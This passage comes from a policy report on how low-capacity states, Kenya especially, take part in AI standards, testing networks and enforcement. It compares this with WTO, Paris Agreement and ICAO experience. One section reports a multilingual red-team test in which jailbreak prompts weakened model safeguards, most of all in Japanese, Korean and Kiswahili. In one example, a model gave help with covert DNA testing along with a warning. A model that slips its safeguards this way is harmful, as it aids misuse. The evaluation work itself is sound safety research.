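It is also hard to say how much a strict standard costs the countries that didn't write it. The best-known figure concerns aflatoxins, poisons that can cause liver cancer and come from a mould that grows on nuts and grain. In the late 1990s the EU decided to replace its members' varying limits on aflatoxins with common ones stricter than international guidelines.

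In a 2001 World Bank study, Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh estimated the effect of Europe's new aflatoxin limits before they came in. They used data on trade between nine African and 15 European countries from 1989 to 1998 and a gravity model, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them. They added each importer's aflatoxin limit to the model to see how exports varied with it. They estimated that under the new limits, African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe would be 64%, or $670 million, lower than under an international standard. The new limits would prevent about 1.4 deaths a year per billion people, or roughly one death every two years in the EU's population at the time.

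Xiong and Beghin returned to the question in 2012, using data from after the EU had tightened its limits. They tried several estimation methods and found no significant effect on African groundnut exports. Supply problems at home seemed to hold exporters back more than access to Europe did.

The two studies conflict only in part. The first covered cereals and dried fruit as well as nuts, and exporters in the second may have kept their sales but earned less after paying for testing. Still, the $670 million is a forecast, and the later evidence is a good reason not to quote it as money African farmers lost. Likewise, a ministry told that an AI standard will shut out its software firms should first find out how many have a product ready to export.

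### Who votes and who drafts on AI

SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020, according to ISO. By September 2025, it had 49 participating and 26 observing members. The committee counts about a third of its member countries, or roughly 25 of the 75, as developing nations.

That third includes some fairly rich countries. A membership list, apparently from about 2024, names 41 participating members, which divide as follows under recent World Bank income groups.

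| Region | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Asia, Middle East and Pacific | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Americas | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 41 |

The three low-income members were the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Uganda. No Caribbean or Pacific island state was on the list. Kenya was also absent, although its standards bureau, KEBS, has a national committee that covers AI. In 2024 that committee put a draft code of practice for AI applications out for public comment (KEBS, *Public Review Cover Letter DKS 3007_2024_AI Code of Practice*, 2024).

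The people who run the drafting come from far fewer countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists 19 officer posts, such as chairs, working-group convenors and secretaries. The United States and Ireland hold four each, Japan three and Britain two. The only African officer is Avashlin Moodley of South Africa, who helps lead the group on natural language processing. Another ISO committee, on language and terminology, appointed him. No Latin American or low-income country holds a post.

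Ireland is the most encouraging case for a small state. It has just over five million people, yet three officers who stayed with the subject were enough for it to hold as many posts as the United States. A poor country couldn't simply copy it, because Ireland is rich, works in English and hosts the European offices of many technology companies. China, by contrast, holds one post, although the United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that it is now the most active participant across ISO and the IEC as a whole.

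Voting membership is also a burden, because participating members must vote and SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025. If each project came to a vote once a year, a member would cast more than one ballot a week. Observer status is probably the better choice for a three-person desk, because observers receive the drafts and can comment on them without having to vote. The committee has met in Europe, Asia and California but never in Africa or Latin America, so the option to attend online helps. About half of the roughly 250 people at a typical plenary use it.

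The parent committee, which covers information technology in general, has an even narrower membership. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating members for its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo. Nigeria and South Africa were the only African members, and none of the 25 was a low-income country.

Some of the content of standards comes from outside the national bodies. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, announced that two new ISO/IEC standards on testing AI systems refer to its benchmarks. ISO lists it as a liaison organisation to SC 42, so it can see the committee's documents. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so whoever writes it decides which languages and dangers the test covers. If a state waits for the draft standard before taking part, a consortium may have made those choices years earlier.

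### The ten-member testing network

Governments also develop testing methods in a smaller group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported that Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented the country at the first meeting, in November 2024. No other African country has joined since.

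The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when Britain became coordinator and members dropped "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The American testing body has broader aims for its part in the network, including practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

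In February 2026 the network published eight areas of consensus on how to evaluate AI, including setting a clear objective, reporting methods so that others can repeat a test, and stating uncertainty. The last area listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work differently from place to place.

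A longer guidance document followed later in the year. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it under four headings, none of which concerns languages. The guidance builds on an American draft. Singapore, Canada and France each wrote an accompanying essay on an open question, but Kenya did not. As with ISO, the members that brought text to the meeting seem to have shaped the result.

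*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a researcher who expects AI safety institutes to write testing standards faster than ISO and the IEC, though others may see those standards as less legitimate. The standards may also lack legal weight. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's judges held that a standards body must be open to all WTO members before its standards count as international. A network of ten members would probably fail that test. Its practices would gain force mainly when ISO, a regulator or a large buyer copied them, so a state outside the network still has a chance to comment if they reach SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI.

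### The multilingual test and its results

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a proof-of-concept pilot in November 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The second, in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards hold in different languages. Singapore ran it, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, names Japan and Britain as joint leaders.

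*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's design. The testers used 699 English prompts, 400 of them written by MLCommons, in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated the prompts, in full or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore then ran them on two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third AI model judged each answer, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

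Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English. On average, the human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, with acceptable answers falling to around 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. With 251 prompts, chance could move such a score by about six percentage points either way, so the weakness is probably real. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a category, so a regulator in Nairobi would learn little from a general statement that AI models are safe in that language.

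Privacy results were worse in English than in the other languages, and some of the poorest results on other measures were also in rich countries' languages. The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases) and Telugu (15%), compared with no more than 5% in Kiswahili. Many disagreements resembled one over a prompt from a user who had a lock of a named person's hair and wanted to test its DNA. The model explained what the test would need and added a warning. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the details would help the user go ahead.

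Most of the test's results come from one run per language, and few people checked each language. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current frontier models. The method remains more useful than the scores, particularly the finding that literal translation produces poor tests. For example, Canada's reviewers found a prompt about misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there.

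### What Kenya contributed

In the multilingual test, Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. Its role grew in the third test, which covered AI agents and took place in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenyan researchers built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated data and worked on the cybersecurity analysis. Apart from the leaders, only one other member contributed new tasks.

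Adan and colleagues reviewed the published roles of all ten members in the three tests and found no record of Kenya running a model in any of them. Someone else ran Kenya's fraud tasks and scored them with the leaders' tools. This mattered because automated scoring in the July test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judge had done well in Kiswahili five months earlier, but on a different kind of test.

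Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", in which a participant supplies content while others decide how to use it. They found something similar in 12 African evaluation projects, where teams that designed their own tests but relied on outside computing or model access never became more than partly independent.

Kenya may have no record of running models in the joint tests because dividing the work by language is efficient. Canada, which is rich, has no record of running them either, and the documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Kenya got its own concerns into an international test within a year of joining, which few low-capacity states have managed in any AI forum, but it still couldn't repeat the test on next year's model without help.

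Keeping the work going may be harder than starting it. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but no public record shows that it has dedicated computing power. Most of the country's AI research money comes from foreign governments and multinational companies, according to *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026).

### What a state without a laboratory can add

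A state's most obvious contribution is people who can judge models' answers in its languages, and they cost less than a laboratory. For example, testing two models on 699 prompts produces 1,398 answers. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each would need about 117 hours, or three working weeks. At the $30,000 salary assumed earlier for an official, the review would cost about $1,750, or $3,500 with a second reviewer to catch mistakes. Translating the prompts would cost extra.

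Local knowledge can also change what a test covers. Kenya's tasks on phishing and impersonation are a good model, because fraud in a local language may be common long before a foreign laboratory tests for it. A lawyer can spot prompts that make no sense under national law, as the Canadian reviewers did. Okolo and Raji suggest that governments form groups to examine how standards would work where internet connections are poor. Engineers in California may not anticipate that a safeguard that depends on a constant connection might fail in a rural clinic.

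Incident data could be equally useful, and SC 42 has started a project on reporting AI incidents. A small standards bureau could send the committee a comment asking that its reporting form record the language in which the failure happened and whether the person reporting it is a user, a buyer or the developer. Including 20 real cases from the bureau's own country would help make the comment persuasive. That is too few to show how common a failure is, but enough to show that the form needs a place to record it.

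Simple tests may also be easier to run than they sound. A South African team built and ran a language benchmark on university hardware and rented computing power, with no outside funding, and a Ugandan team used about 20 hours of graphics-processor time for one study. In its essay for the testing network, France advises evaluators with few resources to identify first which decision a test will inform, and to start with a light version. A ministry choosing a chatbot for its clinics might need only 100 questions in the right language to rule out the worst product.

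None of this lets a state check whether a new frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. That takes scarce specialists, a lot of computing power and often access to the model before release, which developers grant to very few. None of the African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied had such access, so their results came after companies had decided to release the models. A low-capacity state has to rely on other people's tests for these dangers, and it can press for several institutes in different countries to run them.

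Kenya has more bargaining power when a test covers its own languages. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Before the next exercise, Kenya could ask for an account that lets its own staff run the Kiswahili tests and that stays open when the next model comes out. It could also ask for the right to publish the results itself.

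## Applying and enforcing the rules with few officials

Even if Kenya's staff could run the Kiswahili tests themselves, a regulator in Nairobi would need the power to act on a bad result. Three jobs remain after governments agree on a rule. Applying it at home means passing a law, inspecting companies and penalising those that break the law. Reporting means telling other governments what the country has done and what has gone wrong. Holding others to the rule means noticing when another country breaks it and getting that country to stop. A ministry can do one of these jobs well and fail at the others, for example by hiring a consultant who writes an excellent report on a law that nobody enforces.

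### Whom poor countries sue at the WTO

The best data on how governments hold each other to account comes from trade. Any WTO member can open a dispute against any other, and the defendant can't block the case. Since late 2019, however, the losing side has been able to stall a ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has no judges.

A poor country might rarely sue because it fears that a powerful defendant would retaliate, perhaps by cutting aid, or because it lacks the people to find and argue a case. Nobody knows how many cases a country ought to bring, so Guzman and Simmons (2005), in *Power Plays and Capacity Constraints*, studied whom each country chose to sue. Weak countries that fear retaliation should tend to sue weak defendants, while those short of staff should tend to sue countries with the largest markets, since a ministry that can manage only one case will choose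 the one it stands to gain most from.

The study covers all 324 requests for consultations, the first formal step in a dispute, from 1995 to 2004. These involved 352 pairs of complainant and defendant. After controlling for trade between the two countries, the type of dispute and other factors, smaller economies tended to sue larger ones. By the main estimate, when one complainant's GDP was half another's, its defendant's economy was about a third larger on average. Complainants with fewer WTO representatives, fewer embassies or less civilian government spending also tended to sue larger economies. So did those with smaller military budgets, although the fear explanation predicts the opposite.

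The study covers only cases that governments filed, and Guzman and Simmons acknowledge that power could still affect how many cases a country brings. The data also include just one least developed country, Bangladesh, which brought a single case over Indian duties on batteries. They therefore provide little evidence about the poorest members.

Suing a large economy doesn't guarantee a remedy either. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American restrictions on online gambling and won in 2005. Arbitrators later allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the dispute was still unsettled more than a decade after the ruling.

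Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2009), in *Does legal capacity matter?*, measured capacity more directly by surveying all WTO members about their professional staff, their organisation at home and in Geneva, and their experience of WTO work and litigation. They combined the answers into an index and also interviewed more than three dozen representatives in Geneva. Income per person and the number of Geneva delegates, which other researchers had used as stand-ins for capacity, did not correlate strongly with the index. This weakens some of Guzman and Simmons's supporting evidence and is a good reason not to judge an AI desk's capacity by its headcount.

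A companion study, *Does Legal Capacity Matter?* (2008), applied the index to 1,321 antidumping investigations that 17 WTO members opened between 1995 and 2005 against firms in 33 countries. These investigations can lead to extra duties on imports that a government considers unfairly cheap. Countries with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge an investigation at the WTO, and their firms were less likely to face one. The second finding matters more to a small ministry because it suggests that a visible ability to object can deter investigations. But capable governments may also have better-advised exporters, which could explain part of the difference.

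AI has no equivalent of the WTO's dispute system. The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves its parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Subsidised lawyers, like those at the Advisory Centre on WTO Law, would therefore have few cases to argue. A government that suspects a breach would mostly need someone to document it and allies to raise it.

### Who has reported under the Paris Agreement

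The first two-yearly transparency reports under the Paris Agreement were due on 31 December 2024. Least developed countries and small island states could file whenever they chose, so a missing report from one of them is not a breach.

| Group | Reported by the deadline | Reported by 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LDCs and SIDS | 13 of 75 (17%) | 28 of 75 (37%) |
| All other parties | About 72 of 120 (60%) | 105 of 119 (88%) |

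The later figures come from UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) and the earlier figures from UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), with some calculated by subtraction. The second row includes only parties that had filed everything required. *Least Developed Countries (LDCs) NDCs 3.0* (Dhakal, 2026) counted 15 reports from the 44 least developed countries by mid-June. That leaves about 12 from the 30 or so other small island states, so the two groups report at similar rates.

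Staffing is a large part of why low-capacity states struggle to apply international rules. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), more than 20 countries say they rely on a few trained experts, and an office can lose its expertise when they leave. Many also depend on foreign consultants. A group of countries complained that the reporting software suits large emitters better than small islands, whose staff lose time fitting tiny figures into it. An AI incident form designed for a frontier laboratory could waste a small regulator's time in the same way.

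The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can't fine countries. It opened 208 cases in 2025, most of them over late climate plans, and followed up with letters, reminders and consultations. According to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), 13 more countries that were required to file a report did so between October 2025 and March 2026, nearly half of the roughly 28 that had still not filed. Nine least developed countries and small island states also filed in those months, about 16% of those that had not yet done so, although their reports were not overdue and the committee had no grounds to pursue them. The letters may have helped, but the countries that received them also tend to have more staff.

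Twelve countries had not answered a single letter by July 2026. The committee's members disagreed about whether to name them and put off the decision.

The reviewers have fallen behind too. Experts had reviewed 84 of the first reports by then, and the second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026. To save time, UNFCCC (2026) announced a group review of African least developed countries' reports for May in Kigali, alongside training on the reporting tools. Reviewing several small countries' reports together, with the people who wrote them present, would also suit AI safety rules well.

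### Aviation's published audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has regularly audited governments' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors work through hundreds of standard questions on eight parts of the oversight system, including the aviation law, the number of qualified inspectors and whether the authority fixes the problems it finds. A country's score is the percentage of satisfactory answers, and its government writes a plan to close the gaps. ICAO alerts other governments to the most dangerous gaps and publicly names the country if it doesn't fix them quickly.

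Most of the early findings were confidential. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that ICAO should publish results and name any country that had not consented to publication by March 2008.

ICAO links its audit scores to assistance, which probably makes governments more willing to accept their publication. Its regional teams use audit findings to decide what to work on with each government. Some countries also share staff. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, based in Vanuatu, supplies inspectors to island governments that don't have enough work for a full team of their own.

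On average, African countries satisfied well under half of the audit questions in the early 2010s and more than half by the end of the decade. Worldwide, countries have usually scored lowest on qualified technical staff. These scores measure oversight rather than safety, and a small country has too few crashes to show whether its audit prevented any.

Governments that control access to large markets also reinforced the audits. ICAO publicly flagged Thailand in June 2015 over how it certified airlines, and that December the United States barred Thai carriers from starting new American routes. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its airlines. ICAO lifted the flag in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025. The Thai government might have acted much more slowly if the flag had not affected market access.

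An AI audit could check whether a country has a law that lets it suspend a dangerous system and an official who receives incident warnings. Publishing the results is riskier than in aviation, because a list of countries without oversight would be useful to fraudsters. An unsafe airline still has to land somewhere with inspectors, whereas an online scam can reach people abroad without any inspection. Auditors could publish scores and share details of security gaps only with governments that might help.

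### Where someone has to enforce an AI rule

A low-capacity state doesn't need to enforce every AI safety rule, and for some rules its absence hardly matters.

| Activity | Who can act | Effect if a small state does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | The developer's home government and the country hosting the computers | Very small, unless it hosts them |
| Selling or deploying a model | The developer's home government and each country where people use it | Local faults go unnoticed |
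| Misuse, such as fraud or hacking | The countries of the offender, the victim and the servers | Offenders gain a safe base |
| Reporting incidents | The country where the harm occurs | Other countries lose a warning |
| Running a large data centre | The host, and whoever supplies the chips | Nobody else can send inspectors in |

Much of the work on deployment and misuse may not require new AI law. Chesterman argues that governments can deal with bias and ordinary safety failures by ensuring that existing human rights and product liability law applies. In this view, the law still lacks firm limits on AI that nobody can control or contain, and the basic transparency needed to trace every system's actions to a person, company or state. A small ministry could leave those limits mainly to the countries with frontier developers and concentrate on consumer protection and the courts.

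Incident reporting is the hardest job to leave to others. Using data from an OECD monitor, the World Internet Conference put recorded AI incidents at about 400 in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Because the monitor relies on news reports, part of the rise comes from increased press attention. If a chatbot gives wrong doses at a rural clinic, the error may never make the news, and no foreign regulator will report it if the health ministry doesn't.

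### Whether computing could move to lax countries

Like Gill, Chesterman expects companies to seek permissive jurisdictions where they can. Governments could then compete to have the weakest rules. But moving a frontier training run is harder than registering a ship abroad.

Electricity is the first obstacle to hosting the largest new AI data centres, which need about a gigawatt of power each. That is more than six times the peak demand on Barbados's whole grid, roughly 0.15 gigawatts, and about two-fifths of peak demand in Kenya, which has more than 50 million people. Building one also costs tens of billions of dollars, and investors may hesitate to put that much into a country whose courts and grid they don't trust.

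Chips are the second obstacle, because only a handful of companies design and make the best ones. Since 2023 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to several dozen countries, which in principle lets it keep track of the chips abroad. The World Internet Conference argues that technology controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI, and there is some evidence for this. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and trained models there on rented servers with Nvidia chips. However, the engineers went to Malaysia to get access to chips rather than to find weaker safety rules.

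The need for power and chips therefore makes developers unlikely to move secretly to a poor country for now. A rich country with spare energy is a more plausible host. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, is developing a campus planned for five gigawatts. American developers also have little reason to leave the United States, because its safety code is voluntary.

The obstacles get smaller with time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. As an illustration, if that pace continued for three years, a training run that needs 1,000 megawatts today would need

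1,000 ÷ 2^(36/8) = 44 megawatts.

A mid-sized data centre could supply that. More advanced models would exist by then, but the model would be as dangerous as it is now. A low-capacity state should therefore require large data centres to register before it has any, while no company is lobbying against the idea.

### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes a way to stop such moves. An international AI organisation would set minimum standards for oversight and certify the jurisdictions that meet them. Like ICAO, it would audit governments and leave them to regulate companies. Participating states would refuse imports that contain, or were made with, AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions.

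The design gives a reluctant government a reason to join, and it means the international body doesn't have to inspect every developer. A good precedent is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which Chesterman calls arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Its parties restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty and gave poorer members extra time and money to comply.

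The precedent also suggests that trade restrictions would be hard to apply to much of what AI produces. The protocol's parties considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. A customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model designed a shirt or wrote the software in a washing machine. Restrictions on chips and on direct access to models would be much easier to apply, but they would depend on the United States and China, which would have to accept outside checks on themselves.

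The main danger for low-capacity states is that they will fail certification because they lack staff. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has had this problem with its "grey list" of countries with weak controls. In 2024 it changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and those with large financial sectors. It now generally leaves least developed countries out unless they pose a significant risk. An AI scheme could similarly certify any country that has no large AI data centre and agrees to give notice before one opens. Full inspections would start only when a company planned to build one.

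### Relying on the EU's enforcement

Most low-capacity states will depend for years on what larger regulators do. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and take the model off the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

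Some of this protects people elsewhere. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon will usually sell the same model in Accra as in Berlin. Better security against model theft helps everyone, because a stolen model can do harm anywhere.

The gaps are larger than a ministry might expect:

- The rules cover models that a provider puts on the EU market. A product sold only in Africa falls outside them, and so does much of the research before a release.
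- The act defines the serious risks in terms of their impact on the EU. A failure that harms only Kiswahili speakers in Kenya would probably not qualify.
- Companies send their incident reports to European authorities, which have to protect confidential information. No rule obliges them to warn Nairobi.
- A company can adjust filters, age checks and customer support country by country, even when the model underneath is identical.

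A government can close part of the gap when it buys AI. Its contract could require the supplier to provide the same version and safeguards as in the EU, and to send the government a copy of any serious incident notice about the product on the day it sends the notice to Brussels. These two clauses need no new law and perhaps a tenth of an official's time, but they bind only the government's own suppliers.

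### What Kenya can enforce today

Kenya has done more on AI than most low-income and lower-middle-income countries, yet in 2026 it still had no dedicated AI law. Thiga describes the older laws that regulators can use instead. The Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing, and a 2018 cybercrime law can cover some misuse. A 2023 bill to introduce licensing for AI and robotics met strong opposition from the technology industry and did not pass. Okolo and Raji note that critics had also faulted the bill for lacking effective enforcement. In its national strategy for 2025 to 2030, the government acknowledges that existing laws are insufficient and proposes an AI task force, but sets no date for one.

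The number of Kenyan officials who enforce rules on AI and their budget do not seem to be public. The data protection commissioner can investigate, order a company to change what it does and impose penalties. The maximum penalty is 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower, so even the largest fine would be negligible for a frontier developer. At the $30,000 a year assumed earlier for an official, that fine would pay one salary for about 15 months.

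In August 2023 Kenya's government nevertheless suspended Worldcoin, a foreign technology company's project that paid people in cryptocurrency to have their irises scanned, after it had signed up several hundred thousand Kenyans. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan campaign group, sued, and in 2025 the High Court ruled that the company had collected the data unlawfully and ordered it to delete them. So a state with few inspectors can still enforce a rule if its law lets citizens sue and its officials can suspend a service. The power to suspend probably influences a large company more than a fine does.

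### Whether states obey rules they helped write

Supporters of wider participation often say that it will improve compliance, because states are more likely to obey rules they helped write. The cleanest evidence concerns individuals. In a 2010 experiment by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, American students played a game that rewarded selfish choices. Groups voted on whether to change the payoffs to encourage cooperation, and a computer sometimes overrode the vote. The change increased cooperation 40% more when the students had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. But the students needed no budget or inspectors to cooperate, so the result may not apply to states that lack the means to enforce rules.

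The record of governments is less encouraging, because several have failed to follow rules they helped write. The parties to the Paris Agreement agreed by consensus to submit new climate plans by February 2025. Two months after the deadline, 171 of the 195 had not done so, including many rich countries with large delegations. Canada helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and ratified it, but withdrew in 2011 when it was far from meeting its target. The United States shaped the WTO's rules more than almost any other country, but lost both the cotton case and the case brought by Antigua.

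Simply comparing states that helped draft a rule with states that didn't would be misleading, because the drafters tend to have more interest in the subject and more officials, who also help to apply the rule. They may also have removed the clauses they would have found hardest to obey. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with treaties often shows only that the treaties required little. A better test would compare similarly demanding duties within one treaty, and check whether a government does more to carry out those it proposed than those it merely accepted. This test isn't possible for AI yet, because the leading AI treaty is not in force.

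Taking part in negotiations may improve compliance for practical reasons, even if it does nothing for a government's sense of obligation. An official who negotiated a clause knows what it means and whom to call about it, and a government that chose its own phased dates is less likely to have committed to deadlines it cannot meet.

#### Telling inability from unwillingness

Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in 1993 that governments rarely break treaties deliberately, and that most breaches come from unclear wording, a lack of capacity or delays beyond a government's control. If they are right, help will usually work better than penalties. Countries that missed their Paris Agreement reports told the committee about shortages of staff, money and data, and about political instability and armed conflict. These explanations are all believable, but a government that was unwilling to comply would have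 good reason to give them too.

A country's behaviour is better evidence of why it fails to enforce a rule than the explanation it gives. ICAO's questions are useful because they separate cheap steps from expensive ones. A country that has passed a good aviation law but employs only two inspectors probably lacks money, while one that has plenty of inspectors but never penalises its national airline probably lacks the will. Offering help is another test. If a donor pays for the staff and nothing changes, inability becomes a weaker explanation, though a coup or the loss of one key official could produce the same result.

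Silence is the hardest behaviour to interpret. The 12 countries that never answered the Paris committee may have ignored its letters, or the letters may have gone to officials who had already left. An AI body could reduce this doubt by first asking each government for something easy to provide, such as the name and telephone number of an official who will receive incident warnings. A country at peace that still hasn't supplied a contact after a year of reminders and a visit is probably unwilling rather than unable.

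## Judging whether a rule made with thin participation is legitimate

A government that breaks an AI rule may say that it had no real part in writing the rule. Whether that is a good reason depends on what makes a rule legitimate. The usual standards are state consent, a fair procedure and good results. A rule can meet one of these and fail the others.

### Consent and results

Consent is the traditional standard in international law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not agreed to it. This standard is easy to apply, because anyone can look up who has signed and ratified, but it mostly doesn't account for how freely a state agreed. The convention voids a treaty that a state accepted under an unlawful threat of force, but most lawyers don't extend this to economic pressure. On that view, a government that signs to keep its access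 to a market or a frontier model has validly consented. Consent is also little help in judging technical standards and foreign laws, which can take effect in a country through contracts without its government's agreement.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane raised similar objections in 2006. They argued that weak states may have no realistic alternative to signing, and that a government that doesn't represent its people can't consent on their behalf. They proposed judging an institution instead by whether it respects basic human rights, does more good than the feasible alternatives, and follows its own rules, and whether it is open enough for outsiders to challenge it. They kept a role for consent, but only the consent of democratic states.

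Judging a rule by its results is attractive in AI because the worst harms would cross borders. If a rule stops a company from releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen, people in Malawi are safer whether or not their delegate spoke. But governments disagree about which results are good, and somebody has to decide between them. For example, they would disagree about whether a rule had succeeded if it prevented catastrophic misuse but made AI too expensive for clinics in poor countries. Governments also have to decide whether to accept a rule years before they can see its results.

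### Equal status and equal opportunity

Fair procedure is the standard that thin participation threatens most directly. Luke Tomlinson, a political theorist, worked out what it requires in the UN climate talks, and Klöck and colleagues build on his account. It rests on two principles:

- **Equal status.** Every party deserves recognition and respect as an equal. Formal rights, such as being able to table a proposal or block a consensus, are not enough if others treat a delegation as unimportant.
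- **Equal opportunity to influence decisions.** Influence means the amount of control that a party has over the outcome. Each party should be able to form opinions, make judgements and argue for its interests on equal terms.

COP28 adopted its text while the island negotiators were outside the hall. That is a problem under both standards, even though the islands had the same formal rights as everyone else.

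For Tomlinson, money and staff matter because of what they let a delegation do. Two governments with equal budgets can have very different opportunities if one works in its third language. If nobody has circulated the draft before a meeting, a travel grant that brings a delegate there improves attendance but adds little opportunity.

Klöck and colleagues doubt that equal opportunity is the right goal. Brazil and Nigeria have far more people than Malta, so it isn't obvious that all three should have the same chance to influence a decision. They propose a weaker principle, *sufficient* opportunity, under which a state should be able to influence at least the decisions that may affect its autonomy, even if it can't influence every decision that affects it. For the climate talks, they translate this into a delegation of around 15. Hosts could lower that number by trimming the agenda, which would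 cost less than flying in more people.

The weaker principle is more realistic, and it suits a ministry that can follow only a few subjects. Such a ministry can leave the format of training-data labels to others, but it has a stronger claim to influence a rule on whether its own regulator may switch off a model that its hospitals use. The principle is still demanding when applied to AI. If frontier models could cause a catastrophe, decisions about acceptable risk affect every state's autonomy, so every state would be entitled to some influence over them.

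### Whom a government speaks for

All of these principles apply to states, and a fair procedure among governments can still leave out the people a rule affects. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, has the same voting weight in the UN General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A ministry may also want an AI surveillance system that many of the country's citizens would reject.

For example, EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the G77 and China at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Uruguay, a G77 member, did mention human rights law in its own statement. The bloc's statement expressed governments' wish for access to the technology, but not the concerns of citizens in member states who fear facial recognition.

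Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, make a broader complaint. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) argues that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" because it lets powerful companies act with impunity, and calls for richer countries to accept heavier responsibilities, as in climate law. The networks are unelected, so their statement doesn't settle what people in poor countries want, but it does show that adding governments to a meeting won't satisfy everyone who feels excluded. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) proposes formal routes by which evidence from affected communities could shape the UN's priorities, which seems more practical than looking for perfectly representative delegates.

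### The argument for starting small

Many people who worry about frontier AI think a few governments should write the rules first. In 2009 the writer Moisés Naím made the general argument for what he called minilateralism, which means bringing together the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem. For frontier training that number could be two, since the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

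The argument for letting a small group of states make the rules is stronger in AI than in trade or climate because a rule on frontier training would require nothing of most states. A duty to protect a model from theft, for example, falls on a company in California or Hangzhou. Imposing that duty doesn't need Malawi's consent, and waiting for it would leave Malawians exposed to the risk of theft for longer. A small group can also discuss sensitive test results that shouldn't be shared with 193 delegations, such as how a model helped with a weapon.

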